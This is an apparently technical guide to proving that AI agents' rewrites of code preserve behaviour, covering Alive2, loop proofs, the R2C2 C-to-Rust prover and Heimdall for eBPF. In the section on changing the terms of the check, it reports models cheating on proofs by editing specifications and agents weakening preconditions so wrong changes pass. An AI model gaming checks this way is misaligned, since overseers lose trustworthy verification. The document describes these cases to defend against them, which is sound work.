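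If every pointer might refer to anything, the solver has too many cases to consider. In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues reduce the number of cases by representing a pointer as a block of memory and an offset within it, with a separate array for each block. In their example, a function allocates a new block, stores 42 there, and calls an unknown function `g`. It then writes 37 through the pointer that `g` returns, and returns the contents of the new block. The optimized version skips the allocation and returns 42. This is correct because `g` has no access to the new block's address. The encoding gives the pointer from `g` a range of block numbers that excludes the new block, so the write of 37 cannot affect the array that holds 42. With this encoding, Lee and colleagues found 21 new bugs in LLVM's memory optimizations.

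**Placeholders can replace unchanged functions.** If both versions call a function that the agent did not touch, the solver rarely needs its code. Strichman and Godlin replace the function with an *uninterpreted function*, for which the solver assumes only that equal arguments and equal global variables lead to equal results. This is intended to make the computation needed for a check depend more on the size of the change than on the size of the program. When an agent does change a function, checks of its callers can't use this placeholder unless a separate check first proves the old and new functions equivalent. Alive2 treats calls to unknown functions similarly and requires every call in the new code to correspond to one in the old, so the check fails if an agent adds a valve command that the old code never sent.

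**Ask for a difference.** The final formula states, as in the midpoint example, that the precondition holds and the outputs differ:

pre(x) ∧ old(x) ≠ new(x)

The formula is *satisfiable* if a counterexample exists and *unsatisfiable* if none does, so an unsatisfiable result proves that the old and new code are equivalent. For refinement, the second half of the formula becomes "the new output is not one that the old code permits".

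### Averaging two sensor readings

Suppose a controller averages two unsigned 32-bit sensor readings, `a` and `b`, by computing `(a + b) / 2`. An agent proposes replacing this with `a + (b - a) / 2`, a familiar way to avoid overflow. With no precondition, the solver finds a difference, for example at `a` = 3 and `b` = 0. The old code returns 1. In the new code, `b - a` wraps around to 4,294,967,293 because unsigned numbers cannot be negative. The new code then halves that, rounding down, and adds 3, so it returns 2,147,483,649.

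The old midpoint code in the earlier example used the same formula, which was correct there because `low` never exceeded `high`. But sensor readings come in no particular order, and limiting them to a realistic range would not help, since 3 and 0 are both realistic.

The agent tries again with `(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)`. `a & b` (AND) keeps the bits that are 1 in both numbers, `a ^ b` (XOR) keeps those that are 1 in exactly one, and `>> 1` halves the XOR result, rounding down. A bit set in both numbers counts in full towards the average, and a bit set in only one counts half. For 3 and 6, which are 011 and 110 in binary, the AND is 2 and the XOR is 5. Half of 5, rounded down, is 2, so the total is 4, which matches (3 + 6)/2 rounded down.

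The solver still finds a difference, this time only for very large readings:

| `a` | `b` | `(a + b) / 2` | `a + (b - a) / 2` | `(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2,147,483,649 | 1 |
| 2³¹ | 2³¹ | 0 | 2³¹ | 2³¹ |

When both readings are 2³¹, their sum wraps around to 0. If the sensors deliver 12-bit numbers, no reading exceeds 4095, and the team can add that as a precondition. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers, the whole query is:

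```
(declare-const a (_ BitVec 32))
(declare-const b (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (bvule a #x00000fff))       ; a is at most 4095
(assert (bvule b #x00000fff))       ; b is at most 4095
(define-fun old () (_ BitVec 32)
  (bvudiv (bvadd a b) #x00000002))
(define-fun new () (_ BitVec 32)
  (bvadd (bvand a b) (bvlshr (bvxor a b) #x00000001)))
(assert (distinct old new))         ; the results differ
(check-sat)
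```

The answer is `unsat`. The sum of two such readings is at most 8190, so it never wraps around, and the two versions agree on all 16,777,216 allowed pairs.

### Justifying the precondition

At 2³¹ the new code gives the correct average and the old code does not. A solver reports only that two versions differ, so a counterexample can expose a fault in either one. In Strichman and Godlin's method, the user decides whether each difference is a bug or a legitimate change. If readings that large can occur, the team has found a bug in a system already in service. It should assess the bug and fix it openly, rather than include the fix in a refactoring without mentioning it.

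If they cannot occur, the precondition is reasonable, but the equivalence proof assumes it without checking it. A 12-bit converter never produces a number above 4095, but the function may not receive its readings directly from the converter. Suppose the driver software reports a disconnected sensor as 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number, while the other sensor reads 100. The old code returns 49 and the new code returns 2,147,483,697. An alarm for high readings would stay silent with the old code and sound with the new one, despite a valid proof that the two versions agree on readings up to 4095.

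The converter's data sheet is therefore not enough. The team needs evidence about the code between the converter and the function, such as a driver that rejects larger values, a proof that covers every caller, or a check at the start of the function.

A precondition can also contain a mistake. LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide* includes sample preconditions for developers to copy. The sample for "`x` is a power of two" counts the 1 bits in `x`, but then tests whether `x` equals 1 instead of whether the count does. Anyone who copied it would get a proof that covers only the number 1. A contradictory precondition is worse, because no input satisfies it and so every change passes. Alive2 checks for this case first, but that check would not reveal the mistake in the sample, which does allow one input. A simple safeguard is to confirm that several typical inputs satisfy the precondition before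 relying on the proof.

### Alive2

Alive2 automates all of this for LLVM IR, using the SMT solver Z3. It takes two functions, labelled source and target, and checks whether the target refines the source. It can also run as a plug-in for Clang and check the compiler's optimizations as they happen. To check an agent's change to C code, a team can compile the old and new versions to LLVM IR and give both to Alive2. Preconditions go into the source function as assumptions.

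For each variable, Alive2 records a value and a flag for poison. It also handles *undef*, an unspecified value that may differ each time the program reads it, so `a + a` can be odd. Liao and colleagues omitted undef from their tool because LLVM is phasing it out. Alive2 splits the refinement question into several smaller queries, which check, among other things, whether the new code is undefined only where the old code is and whether the return values and memory match. Splitting the question makes each query easier for Z3 to solve and the error messages more specific.

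Alive2 copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and ignores any execution that needs more. Two copies are usually enough if the optimization doesn't change loops, but an optimization that merges 32 iterations into a single step needs at least 64. CBMC, the checker for C on which Strichman and Godlin built their prototype, also limits loops, but it can test whether the limit was high enough. Proofs that cover every number of iterations need other methods.

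Alive2's developers wanted no false alarms, because compiler developers soon stop using a tool that reports nonexistent bugs. Alive2 often assumes that an instruction it does not support could do anything. If a counterexample depends on that assumption, Alive2 lists the features that prevented a proof instead of reporting a bug. For a safety team, this is an *unknown* verdict and must not count as a pass.

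Other compromises can let a wrong change pass. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on 36 LLVM bugs that others had already reported, and it detected 29. Five of the seven misses occurred because Alive2 assumed that a called function never modifies the caller's local variables, even when it has their address. Of the other two misses, one bug appeared only after about 65,000 loop iterations, and one involved an infinite loop. Alive2 can therefore print "Transformation seems to be correct!" for a change that is wrong.

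Alive2's developers kept running it on LLVM's tests, and by 2021 it had flagged 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen came from errors in Alive2 or tests designed to fail, and some others were already known. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, and LLVM's developers and the researchers had fixed 28 of them by publication.

One of the 47 is a mistake that an agent could easily make. LLVM had reordered a sum of four signed 8-bit numbers, from `a + b + c + d` to `(a + c) + (b + d)`, so that it could do two additions at once. With the values 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original order gives running totals of 0, 100 and 0, all within the range of −128 to 127. The new order starts with 100 + 100, which overflows, but the additions were still marked to let the compiler assume that signed overflow never happens. The fix was to remove that marking from the new code, so that the overflow wraps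 around and the total is still 0.

Alive2 was less successful on whole applications. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, and compared functions before and after optimization. Of about 24,000 pairs that differed, Alive2 proved 22% and refuted 84. More than half contained features it did not support at the time, and it ran out of time or memory on most of the others. The unsupported features included function pointers and the volatile variables that embedded software uses to communicate with hardware.

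Alive2 is now part of LLVM development. Berger and colleagues counted more than 900 entries in LLVM's issue tracker that link to its online version. Under LLVM's contributor guide, each proposed optimization should come with at least one Alive2 proof, and contributors should prove the general rule, not just one instance. For signed numbers, for example, "`x` divided by `C` is less than `x`" can be replaced by "`x` is greater than 0" when `C` is 123 but not when `C` is 1, so a proof for 123 alone does not establish the general rule.

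Researchers now use Alive2 to judge AI agents as well. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* gave four models 19 optimizations that LLVM's developers had already added, with three attempts at each. The researchers ran the patched compilers on up to 1,000 generated test programs per task and checked the output with Alive2. Alive2 found incorrect transformations in GPT 5.4 mini's patches for seven tasks, GPT 5.4's for five and Gemini 3 Flash's for four. It found none in Claude Sonnet 4.6's patches or in the human-written patches. Newer models have since replaced these four, but the same check works on any model's patches.

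When Alive2 runs out of time, the guide suggests trying narrower integers, such as 8-bit instead of 32-bit, or telling Alive2 to assume that no input is undef. This is reasonable for a compiler developer who wants quick evidence about a general rule, but the simplified check does not establish that a specific change to safety-critical code preserves its behavior. Liao and colleagues point out that a proof at one width leaves every other width unverified. A controller that uses 32-bit readings therefore needs a proof for 32 bits.

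## Loops, changed data layouts and proofs written by AI

A checker can translate code without loops into a formula of fixed size, but it can't do this directly for a loop that may run any number of times. Alive2 copies the loop's body a fixed number of times, which leaves longer runs unchecked. Covering every run requires a fact that stays true however often the loop repeats. Until recently, a person or a specialized algorithm had to find each such fact, but AI agents can now find many of them.

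### Why no method settles every pair

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. An equivalence checker that always gave the right answer could decide this, so no such checker can exist. For any program P that needs no input, it could compare `return 0` with a program that runs P and then returns 0. The two are fully equivalent if and only if P stops. The same argument applies to partial equivalence if the second program returns 1 instead, because the two are then partially equivalent if and only if P never stops.

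So equivalence is *undecidable*, meaning that no checker can always give the right answer. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through all its states. But even a controller with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, which is too many to check one by one.

This result concerns arbitrary pairs of programs, but a change usually leaves most of a program as it was. Strichman and Godlin argue that comparing two similar versions can be easier in practice than proving one program correct, partly because the comparison splits naturally into smaller problems.

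### When unrolling is enough

When a loop has a fixed limit, a checker can unroll it, replacing it with one copy of its body per iteration. For a loop that goes through a buffer of 16 samples, 16 copies cover every run, and the result is a full proof once a tool such as CBMC confirms that a 17th iteration is impossible. Control software contains many loops like this, so unrolling is worth trying first. However, the formula grows with every copy, and nesting multiplies the copies, so two nested loops of 100 iterations each need 10,000 copies of the inner body.

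If the number of loop iterations depends on the input, two versions of a program can differ only after more iterations than any practical bound allows. One of the faulty translations described below goes wrong only on strings of more than four billion characters.

### Running two loops in step

Suppose a function adds up `n` sensor readings, and an agent replaces the index with a moving pointer:

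```c
uint32_t total_old(const uint16_t *s, uint32_t n) {
    uint32_t sum = 0;
    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += s[i];
    return sum;
}

uint32_t total_new(const uint16_t *p, uint32_t m) {
    uint32_t acc = 0;
    while (m > 0) {
        acc += *p;
        p++;
        m--;
    }
    return acc;
}
```

A checker can alternate between the two loops, running one iteration of the old loop and then one of the new. This is easier than running one function after the other and comparing the results, which would require a complete description of what each loop computes (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019, *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*). The program that alternates between the loops is a *product program*. *Relational Verification Using Product Programs* (Barthe, Crespo and Kunz, 2011) gives a general definition of product programs, which turn a claim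 about two programs into an ordinary claim about one.

The proof now needs only a relation between the two sets of variables that holds whenever both loops are about to test their conditions:

acc = sum,  p = s + i,  m = n − i,  i ≤ n

Three checks complete the proof:

1. At the start, `i` and both totals are 0, `p` equals `s` and `m` equals `n`, so the relation holds.
2. Each iteration preserves it. Since `m` is `n − i` and `i` is at most `n`, `m` is above 0 exactly when `i` is below `n`, so the loops either both continue or both stop. If they continue, the old loop adds `s[i]` and the new one adds the reading at `p`, which is the same reading. Then `i` goes up by one, `p` moves forward by one and `m` goes down by one, and all four parts still hold.
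3. When the loops stop, `acc` equals `sum`, so the functions return the same number.

By induction, the functions agree for every `n`. Each check covers at most one pass through the loop body, so a solver can do all three.

The relation has to exclude unreachable states that would make a check fail. Without the part `i ≤ n`, the solver could set `i` to `n + 1` in the second check. Then `m` would wrap around to 4,294,967,295, and the new loop would continue after the old one had stopped. The check would fail even though no real run reaches that state. So when a check of this kind fails, either the change is wrong or the relation is too weak.

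A proof of refinement can use the same idea, known as *simulation*, by showing that the old program can match every step of the new one. *Translation Validation for Compilation Verification* (Kasampalis, 2021) describes Keq, a checker based on a two-way version of simulation. Keq takes the definitions of the two languages as input, so it isn't tied to one compiler pass. On two phases of LLVM, it validated 4,331 and 4,574 of the 4,732 functions whose features it supported. But each phase needed its own program to propose the matching points and relations, and one of those programs relied on hints from the compiler.

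### When the iterations do not line up

Running loops in step works as long as the iterations correspond in some regular way. Common rewrites make this progressively harder:

| Change to the loop | How iterations correspond | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Index replaced by a moving pointer | One to one | A relation like the one above |
| Two elements handled per iteration | Two to one, with one left over if the length is odd | An alignment that depends on the input |
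| Inner loop of *m* steps replaced by one calculation | *m* to one | A fact about what the inner loop computes |
| Array summed from the other end | No useful match until the end | A proof that the order of addition does not matter |

Churchill and colleagues automated equivalence checking for loops that process several elements per iteration. Their tool runs both programs on test inputs and records the values of their variables. It then picks a candidate equation between one variable from each program, such as the position each has reached in an array, and pairs the points in the two runs where the equation holds. From these pairs it derives an alignment of the programs and a list of relations that held in every run, which SMT solvers then try to prove. The tests only supply candidates for the solvers to prove, so poor tests can make the proof fail but can't make a wrong change pass.

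Churchill and colleagues tried this on 28 loops that compilers had rewritten to process several elements at once. They used two compilers, which produced 56 pairs of programs, and the tool proved 55 of them equivalent. However, they had replaced the loops' floating-point data with integers and assumed that different arrays never overlap. The typical pair took 45 hours of processor time, which cost about $0.45 on rented machines. The tool also verified a hand-optimized `strlen`, the C library function that measures a string, in 3.3 minutes. That version reads eight characters at a time and may read past the end of the string.

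The last two rows of the table are harder. *The WhyRel Prototype for Relational Verification* (2023) describes matching an unbounded number of iterations with a single one as a challenge for automated tools. When two loops sum an array from opposite ends, they have added different readings at every point before the end, so their running totals may differ. If the readings are unsigned integers, the final totals agree, but the proof has to use the fact that addition can be reordered. If they are floating-point numbers, the order affects the rounding, so the two versions are not equivalent.

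### Checking one function at a time

*Regression verification*, the method of Strichman and Godlin, avoids the search for a relation. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022) describes their tool, RVT, which starts with functions that call no others and moves up through their callers. After proving a pair of functions equivalent, RVT replaces both with the same placeholder, an uninterpreted function. It turns every loop into a function that calls itself once per iteration, so it can treat loops and recursion the same way.

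To compare two recursive functions, RVT replaces the recursive calls inside both bodies with a shared placeholder. In effect, it assumes that the inner calls agree and then proves that the outer ones do. The reasoning isn't circular, because a call that finishes contains only finitely many calls, and the innermost ones make no further calls. The rule adapts one that Tony Hoare published in 1971 for a single procedure. The resulting code has no loops or recursion, so CBMC can check it. The proof establishes only partial equivalence, so full equivalence needs a separate proof that both versions finish on the same inputs.

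The relation is always that equal inputs give equal outputs, so nobody has to invent it. This suits changes that leave a loop's structure alone, such as replacing `x * 2` with `x + x` in its body. The relation does not fit the sensor example, where the old loop becomes a function of `s`, `n`, `i` and `sum`, and the new one a function of `p`, `m` and `acc`. Their calls have different arguments, so the placeholder may return different results.

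Sayedoff and Strichman extended the method to some functions whose calls do not match at first. Their example is two functions that compute Fibonacci numbers. For an input of 4, the first calls itself with 3 and 2, and the second with 2 and 1. If the tool expands the first function's call for *n* − 1 once, both functions make calls only for *n* − 2 and *n* − 3, and the proof succeeds. The tool can find such expansions automatically, but they note that none exists for two functions that sum an array in opposite directions.

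### Asking an AI for the relation

In all these methods, checking a relation is routine but finding one is hard. An agent that has just rewritten a loop can presumably give some reason why the rewrite is correct, so a team can ask it for the relation.

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tests how well models prove that programs are equivalent. One of its examples comes from a program that draws the Mandelbrot set pixel by pixel. An inner loop updates `x` and `y`, which must be zero at the start of each pixel. The original program resets them at the end of a pixel, while the optimized version resets them at the start of the next. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both correctly judged the programs equivalent and gave plausible reasons. But Opus incorrectly claimed that `x` and `y` have the same values in both programs whenever an iteration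 of the outer loop begins. In one run, (`x`, `y`) is (0, 0) at that point in the original and (5, 0) in the optimized version. Sol's argument needed a relation between the two programs' variables at the same point, but Sol never stated one.

The correct relation has three cases: before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last. Wang and colleagues then asked for the argument in a format that a program can check, where each claim consists of two pieces of code and the conditions that hold before and after them. A solver tests each claim, and a second checker tests whether the claims fit together. Sol's proof passed on the first attempt. Opus needed two rounds of refinement, in which it supplied the three-case relation.

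Wang and colleagues gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages. Without feedback, 56.4% of the proofs passed, and the rate for individual models ranged from 36% to 94%. When the checker reported errors and the models could revise, 80% passed, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. All the pairs were equivalent, so the study did not test how models respond when asked to justify a wrong change.

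Ye and colleagues had agents write the new code and the proof together in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents produced faster versions of 156 of the 189 short functions, along with proofs. One function found the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying every combination. The agent replaced it with a version that fills in a table and runs more than 4,000 times faster. To prove the two versions equal, the agent had to find a lemma linking each table lookup to the recursive search it replaces.

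Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues also had agents translate programs into it from C, C++, Go and Rust. In 17 of these, agents made 92 proved improvements. But the Lean versions were only tested against the originals, not proved equivalent to them. Even after optimization, they ran at about a seventh of the originals' speed. For code that must remain in C or move to Rust, the proof has to cover the code in those languages.

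### R2C2: proving translations from C to Rust

Rust's compiler rules out many of the memory errors that are common in C, which makes C-to-Rust translation an attractive job for agents. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, which proves in Rocq that a Rust translation refines the original C program. Earlier tools, such as VERT and RustAssure, check loops only up to a bound or explore only some of the possible paths.

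Existing formal definitions of C and Rust describe behaviour in different terms, so R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR and compares the results. It turns off optimizations such as loop unrolling, which could introduce needless differences between the two versions.

C and Rust still store data differently after compilation. The worked example, `has_duplicate`, copies an array, sorts the copy and reports whether any two neighbours are equal. In C, the copy is a block of memory with its length in a separate variable. In Rust, it is a `Vec`, a small record that holds a block's address, capacity and length. Comparing the two byte by byte would be pointless, so R2C2 relates both to the list of numbers they represent, which Kim and colleagues call a *common abstraction*. R2C2 has these for lists, strings, records, two-dimensional tables and files.

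The proof for `has_duplicate` follows the two programs in parallel:

1. Both receive the same list, and after copying, the C block and the `Vec` both represent it.
2. Each language's sorting function has a specification, which states that it replaces a list with its sorted version. The two copies therefore still represent the same list, and the proof never has to examine how either function sorts.
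3. The C loop compares the elements at positions `i − 1` and `i`, while the Rust loop moves a window of two elements along the `Vec`. The relation is that both copies represent the same sorted list and that the window starts at `i − 1`. Each iteration compares the same two numbers, so either both loops stop with the same answer or both continue.
4. The Rust program frees its memory, and both functions return the same result.

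The complete proof is a chain of four refinements, and only the one comparing the two programs is specific to the translation. The other three deal mainly with how the programs connect to library functions. Kim and colleagues proved these three once for all programs, so an agent has much less to prove for each translation.

A user supplies the C code, the Rust code, the function's name and any restrictions on its inputs, such as that a list is not empty. One agent decides which C argument corresponds to which Rust argument. An ordinary program then writes the theorem and the fixed parts of the proof, and a second agent proves the rest. If Rocq rejects the proof, the second agent tries again. If it concludes that the theorem is false, it proposes an input on which the programs differ, and the tool runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference. The C program runs in a mode that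 detects undefined behaviour, because an input that triggers it is not a valid counterexample.

### What R2C2 proved and what it missed

Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on 519 C programs that GPT-6 Sol had translated into safe Rust. Most were short algorithms. The programs averaged 13.3 lines, and the longest had 154.

| Outcome | Translations | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 486 | |
| Counterexample, translation wrong | 3 | Very long string (1), failed memory allocation (2) |
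| Counterexample, translation correct | 23 | Signed overflow (20), access beyond a row of a table (3) |
| No answer | 7 | Recursive records (4), other unsupported features (3) |

The first faulty translation differs from the original on very long strings. The C program stores the string's length in a 32-bit integer, so a length of 2³² + 3 becomes 3, and the program copies three characters. The Rust program shortens the length in the same way but then goes through the whole string, runs past the end of its array and stops with an error. In the other two faulty translations, the C program continues with a null pointer if it runs out of memory, while the Rust program stops. Kim and colleagues suggest that some users may accept this difference because allocation rarely fails. It could still matter on a controller with little memory.

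The 23 false alarms arose because R2C2 works on LLVM IR. In one program, C code computes `sum + 1`, which is undefined if `sum` is already the largest possible integer. Clang had compiled the addition into an instruction that wraps around, so the C program's LLVM IR had a definite result, which differed from the Rust program's. R2C2 therefore reported a counterexample, and a person had to recognize that the C source allowed the difference. The two compiled programs do behave differently, which could interest a team whose old binary has been in service for years.

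With GPT-6.1 Sol, R2C2 took an average of 23.3 minutes and $2.91 for each of the 512 translations on which it reached an answer. The medians were 13.0 minutes and $1.09. The most expensive, a program with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. Kim and colleagues also tried four models on 21 of the programs, and three of the models proved all 21. On the seven hardest, Claude Opus 5.5 was faster than Sol, averaging 137 minutes against 193, but cost more than twice as much.

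Kim and colleagues also applied R2C2 to QOI, a small image-compression library with 312 lines of C. They proved the translations of its functions for reading and writing an image file, which took the agent 12.6 and 7.0 hours respectively. R2C2 treats opening, reading and closing a file as visible events, which must occur in the same order in both programs. This is stricter than necessary, because a Rust program that reads in one call what the C program reads in several would fail the check even if it obtained the same data. R2C2 also does not model how C buffers file data.

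Each proof covers one public function, so a library with several needs a proof for each. It also covers only a single call, starting from the program's initial memory. Many control routines keep data between calls, such as a running average of recent readings. For those routines, a proof about the first call doesn't cover the second, and the team would also have to prove that the two versions' stored data still correspond after each call.

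### Trusting a proof from an untrusted agent

Rocq's kernel checks every step of a proof, so a proof it accepts is just as reliable whether the agent understood the program or tried steps at random until one worked. An agent's own assessment of its proof is much weaker evidence. In the study by Wang and colleagues, models accepted 27 of 411 claims that a solver had refuted.

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one the team wanted. An agent could weaken the theorem, add a step it cannot prove as an axiom, or change the code being compared. R2C2 therefore lets its second agent edit only the proof files and checks that the finished proof contains no new axioms or skipped steps. Ye and colleagues run the final check in a fresh copy of the repository, so nothing the agent declared can alter the original function.

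Kim and colleagues write that the agents need not be trusted, because Rocq checks their proofs. That is true of the second agent, but the first agent chooses how to match the arguments, and its choice becomes part of the theorem. Suppose a translation swaps two integer parameters, and the agent matches them in the swapped order. The proof will succeed, but a caller that passes the values in the old order will get a different result. A person should review the matching, which is short. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) similarly concludes that agents work best when a machine checks small edits and people review what the statements mean.

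R2C2's trusted base also includes:

- Rocq's kernel and the formal definitions of behaviour and refinement.
- The formal description of LLVM IR and the program that reads LLVM IR files into Rocq.
- The models of library functions. Kim and colleagues proved that their specifications of C functions match their models of those functions, but they assumed the specifications of the 49 Rust functions.
- The replacement of LLVM's undef values, which the formal description does not cover. R2C2 turns them into poison on the C side and zero on the Rust side. Both replacements make the theorem easier to prove, and Kim and colleagues argue that they are harmless in most cases if the translation uses only safe Rust.
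- The compilers. The theorem relates two LLVM IR programs, so it extends to the C source and the final Rust binary only if Clang and the Rust compiler are correct.

Kim and colleagues chose the input restrictions for each of the 519 programs by hand, and the proofs cover only inputs that meet them. A team would have to justify its own restrictions, as it would any other precondition.

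## Accepting, repairing or escalating a change

A team should decide how it will act on a checker's verdicts before the first change arrives, because people are most tempted to accept a change without proper scrutiny when they are waiting for it.

| Verdict | What the team does | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Confirms that the check used the approved precondition and settings | Accept the change and record the assumptions |
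| Refuted | Runs both versions on the counterexample and works out which is wrong | Repair the change, fix the old code separately, or justify a new precondition |
| Unknown | Splits the change, narrows the precondition or tries a stronger method | A proof, a refutation, a person's decision, or no change |

### Acting on the verdict

The team can accept a proved change once someone has recorded what the proof assumed. The record should identify the exact old and new code, the precondition and the evidence for it, any limit on loops, the compiler and its options, and the checker's version and settings. If the plant later installs sensors that deliver 16-bit readings, the team can find every proof that assumed 12-bit readings and repeat those checks.

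If the checker refutes a change but both versions agree when the team runs them on the counterexample, the checker has modelled something wrongly and the verdict becomes *unknown*. If they differ, there are three explanations:

- The new code is wrong. The agent receives the counterexample and tries again.
- The old code is wrong. The team fixes it in a change of its own, with its own review, and then compares the rewrite with the corrected version.
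- The input cannot occur. The team adds a precondition, with evidence, and repeats the check.

If nobody can tell which explanation is right, the change stays out.

When the verdict is unknown, splitting the change into smaller commits is usually the easiest thing to try. Splitting the check by function also helps. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a tool in which agents propose a contract for each function, stating what its callers must supply and what it guarantees. An existing bounded checker looks for violations, and the tool tests each counterexample before tightening the contract. The tool then uses the contract in place of the function when checking the function's callers.

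Narrowing the precondition can make the check easier for a solver, since a circuit that multiplies 12-bit numbers is much smaller than one that multiplies 32-bit numbers. But each added restriction needs the same justification as the original precondition. *LiveFMBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written specifications, warns that an incomplete precondition may invalidate a verification even when the specification looks plausible.

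If a loop is blocking the equivalence check, a stronger method may resolve it, such as the AI-written Rocq proofs that Kim and colleagues obtained. Otherwise the team sends the change to a person, with the reason for the verdict and a list of the parts already proved. That person can also reject the change. The old code still works, so the team loses only the improvement, and a small gain in speed rarely justifies an unproved edit to a shutdown routine.

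### Who may change the terms of the check

An agent that can edit the precondition can make a wrong change pass. In the sensor example, adding `a <= b` to the 12-bit limit would turn the refutation of `a + (b - a) / 2` into a proof, without changing what the sensors deliver. An agent instructed to make the check pass could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it is a short way to follow the instruction.

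*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes training models to write proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust. The models cheated most often by modifying the specification. In one example, a model deleted the keyword that introduces a function's guarantees. This turned the guarantees into assumptions and made the function trivial to prove. Smaller models were especially prone to this, and without a filter, training made them cheat more and more. The researchers therefore wrote a program that fingerprints each function's specification before and after the model's work and rejects any output in which the fingerprint has changed.

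A team can protect preconditions, existing tests and checker settings in the same way. The agent may propose a precondition or add a test, but a person who did not write the change should approve any new precondition, any edit to an existing test and any change to the settings, especially to loop limits and the treatment of unsupported features. The check should run under an account that the agent cannot write to. A second AI agent can usefully comment on a proposed precondition, but its agreement should not count as approval because it may share the first agent's misunderstanding, particularly if both use the same model.

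### Heimdall

*HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) applies much of this procedure to eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter network packets or trace which files a process opens. Before loading one, the kernel checks that it stays within permitted memory and that it finishes. Because no loop can run forever, eBPF programs are good candidates for a full proof.

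Heimdall translates them from C to Rust in six stages:

1. A language model writes the Rust version, using Aya, a Rust library for eBPF.
2. The Rust compiler and the kernel's own verifier test it, and any errors go back to the model.
3. A pattern matcher rejects code that bypasses Aya's safer functions.
4. A tool symbolically executes both programs, which by now exist as the same kind of bytecode.
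5. Z3 searches for an input on which they differ.
6. If Z3 finds one, a model decides whether the translation is wrong or the C program has a bug.

*Symbolic execution* runs a program on symbols instead of particular numbers. At each branch it follows both directions and records the condition for each. In an example from Dasu and colleagues, a program counts each process's read operations in a table. Symbolic execution finds two paths. If the table has an entry for the process, the program adds 1 to it, and if not, it stores 1. Z3 then compares this program with the Rust version by searching for a process, an initial table and a key such that the two programs leave different entries under that key. If there are none, the final tables agree for every process and every initial table. Heimdall also compares return values and the sequence of events that each program sends out.

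With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, Heimdall proved 109 of 115 programs equivalent, taking 17.7 minutes and costing $3.04 on average. For three more, it proved some entry points equivalent and ran out of time or memory on the others. The remaining three exceeded its limits entirely. Dasu and colleagues propose checking one function at a time to handle larger programs, which amounts to splitting the change.

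Dasu and colleagues also tested the checker by running 43 kinds of instruction on 200 random inputs each. The results matched those of a separate interpreter, except where the interpreter had a bug. For ten whole programs, the model's predictions matched the real kernel on all 200 network packets. The checker also caught all 119 small edits that the researchers made to change a program's behaviour. Symbolic execution cannot distinguish an ordinary update from an *atomic* one, which other processors cannot interrupt halfway. Heimdall therefore counts the atomic instructions in both programs and rejects a proof of equivalence if the Rust version has fewer. Dasu and colleagues call this a coarse heuristic because it does not establish that each update is atomic where it needs to be.

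### What Heimdall's proofs assume

Heimdall proves *conditional equivalence*. For every input *x*, every table and every key *k*:

safe(x) ⇒ out_C(x) = out_Rust(x) and table_C(x, k) = table_Rust(x, k)

Here *out* covers the return value and the events sent. The condition *safe* requires that every call to a kernel function succeeds and that any memory the program has not written contains zeros.

Both parts exist because a good translation of careless C behaves differently from the original. For example, a C program might ignore a failed read and carry on with whatever is in its buffer, while the Rust version stops at the failure. A strict check would reject the Rust version, but under the condition the two count as equivalent.

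The condition also leaves every failed call outside the proof. Heimdall found and fixed 137 places in the 115 programs where the C code did not check whether a call had succeeded. The proof does not cover the new error handling in those places. This may be acceptable for a tracing tool, but in a controller, the response to a failed sensor read may be the main reason the code exists, so a team would need to check the failure paths separately. Heimdall can switch off either part of the condition, and Dasu and colleagues use this option to look for bugs.

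### Repair by counterexample

When Z3 finds a difference, Heimdall evaluates both programs on the input that produces it and classifies the error, for instance as a truncated number or a missing write. The model receives both outputs and the code locations associated with the difference. If it identifies the translation as the cause, it writes a new version, which has to pass every earlier stage again, so a repair that fixes one difference but introduces another fails.

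Dasu and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback on 51 of the programs by comparing coding agents working alone with two versions of Heimdall. One version calls the model from a fixed script, and the other gives an agent the checks as tools.

| Setup | Models | Proved equivalent | Also passed the kernel and safety checks | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 4 | 6–11 of 51 | 2–6 | $0.13–$1.23 |
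| Heimdall, fixed script | 3 | 23–32 | 23–32 | $1.42–$3.26 |
| Heimdall, agent with tools | 4 | 36–50 | 35–50 | $0.62–$3.94 |

The agents working alone stopped when they believed their translation was equivalent, and they were usually wrong by Heimdall's standard. That standard is strict, and across all setups about 27% of equivalence failures arose because one version kept a value in a table and the other in a global variable. But the same models did far better with the checker's feedback. Opus 4.6 went from 11 proofs to 50. GPT-5.4 gained least from the tools, reaching 36, because it tended to give up early instead of fixing the errors.

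### Translation error or old bug

Some differences have no acceptable repair. Suppose a C program passes the wrong buffer size to a function that fetches a process's name, so the name comes back cut short. Aya's version of the function takes no size and always returns the whole name. To match the C program, the model would have to bypass Aya, which the third stage forbids. Heimdall stops and reports a bug in the C program.

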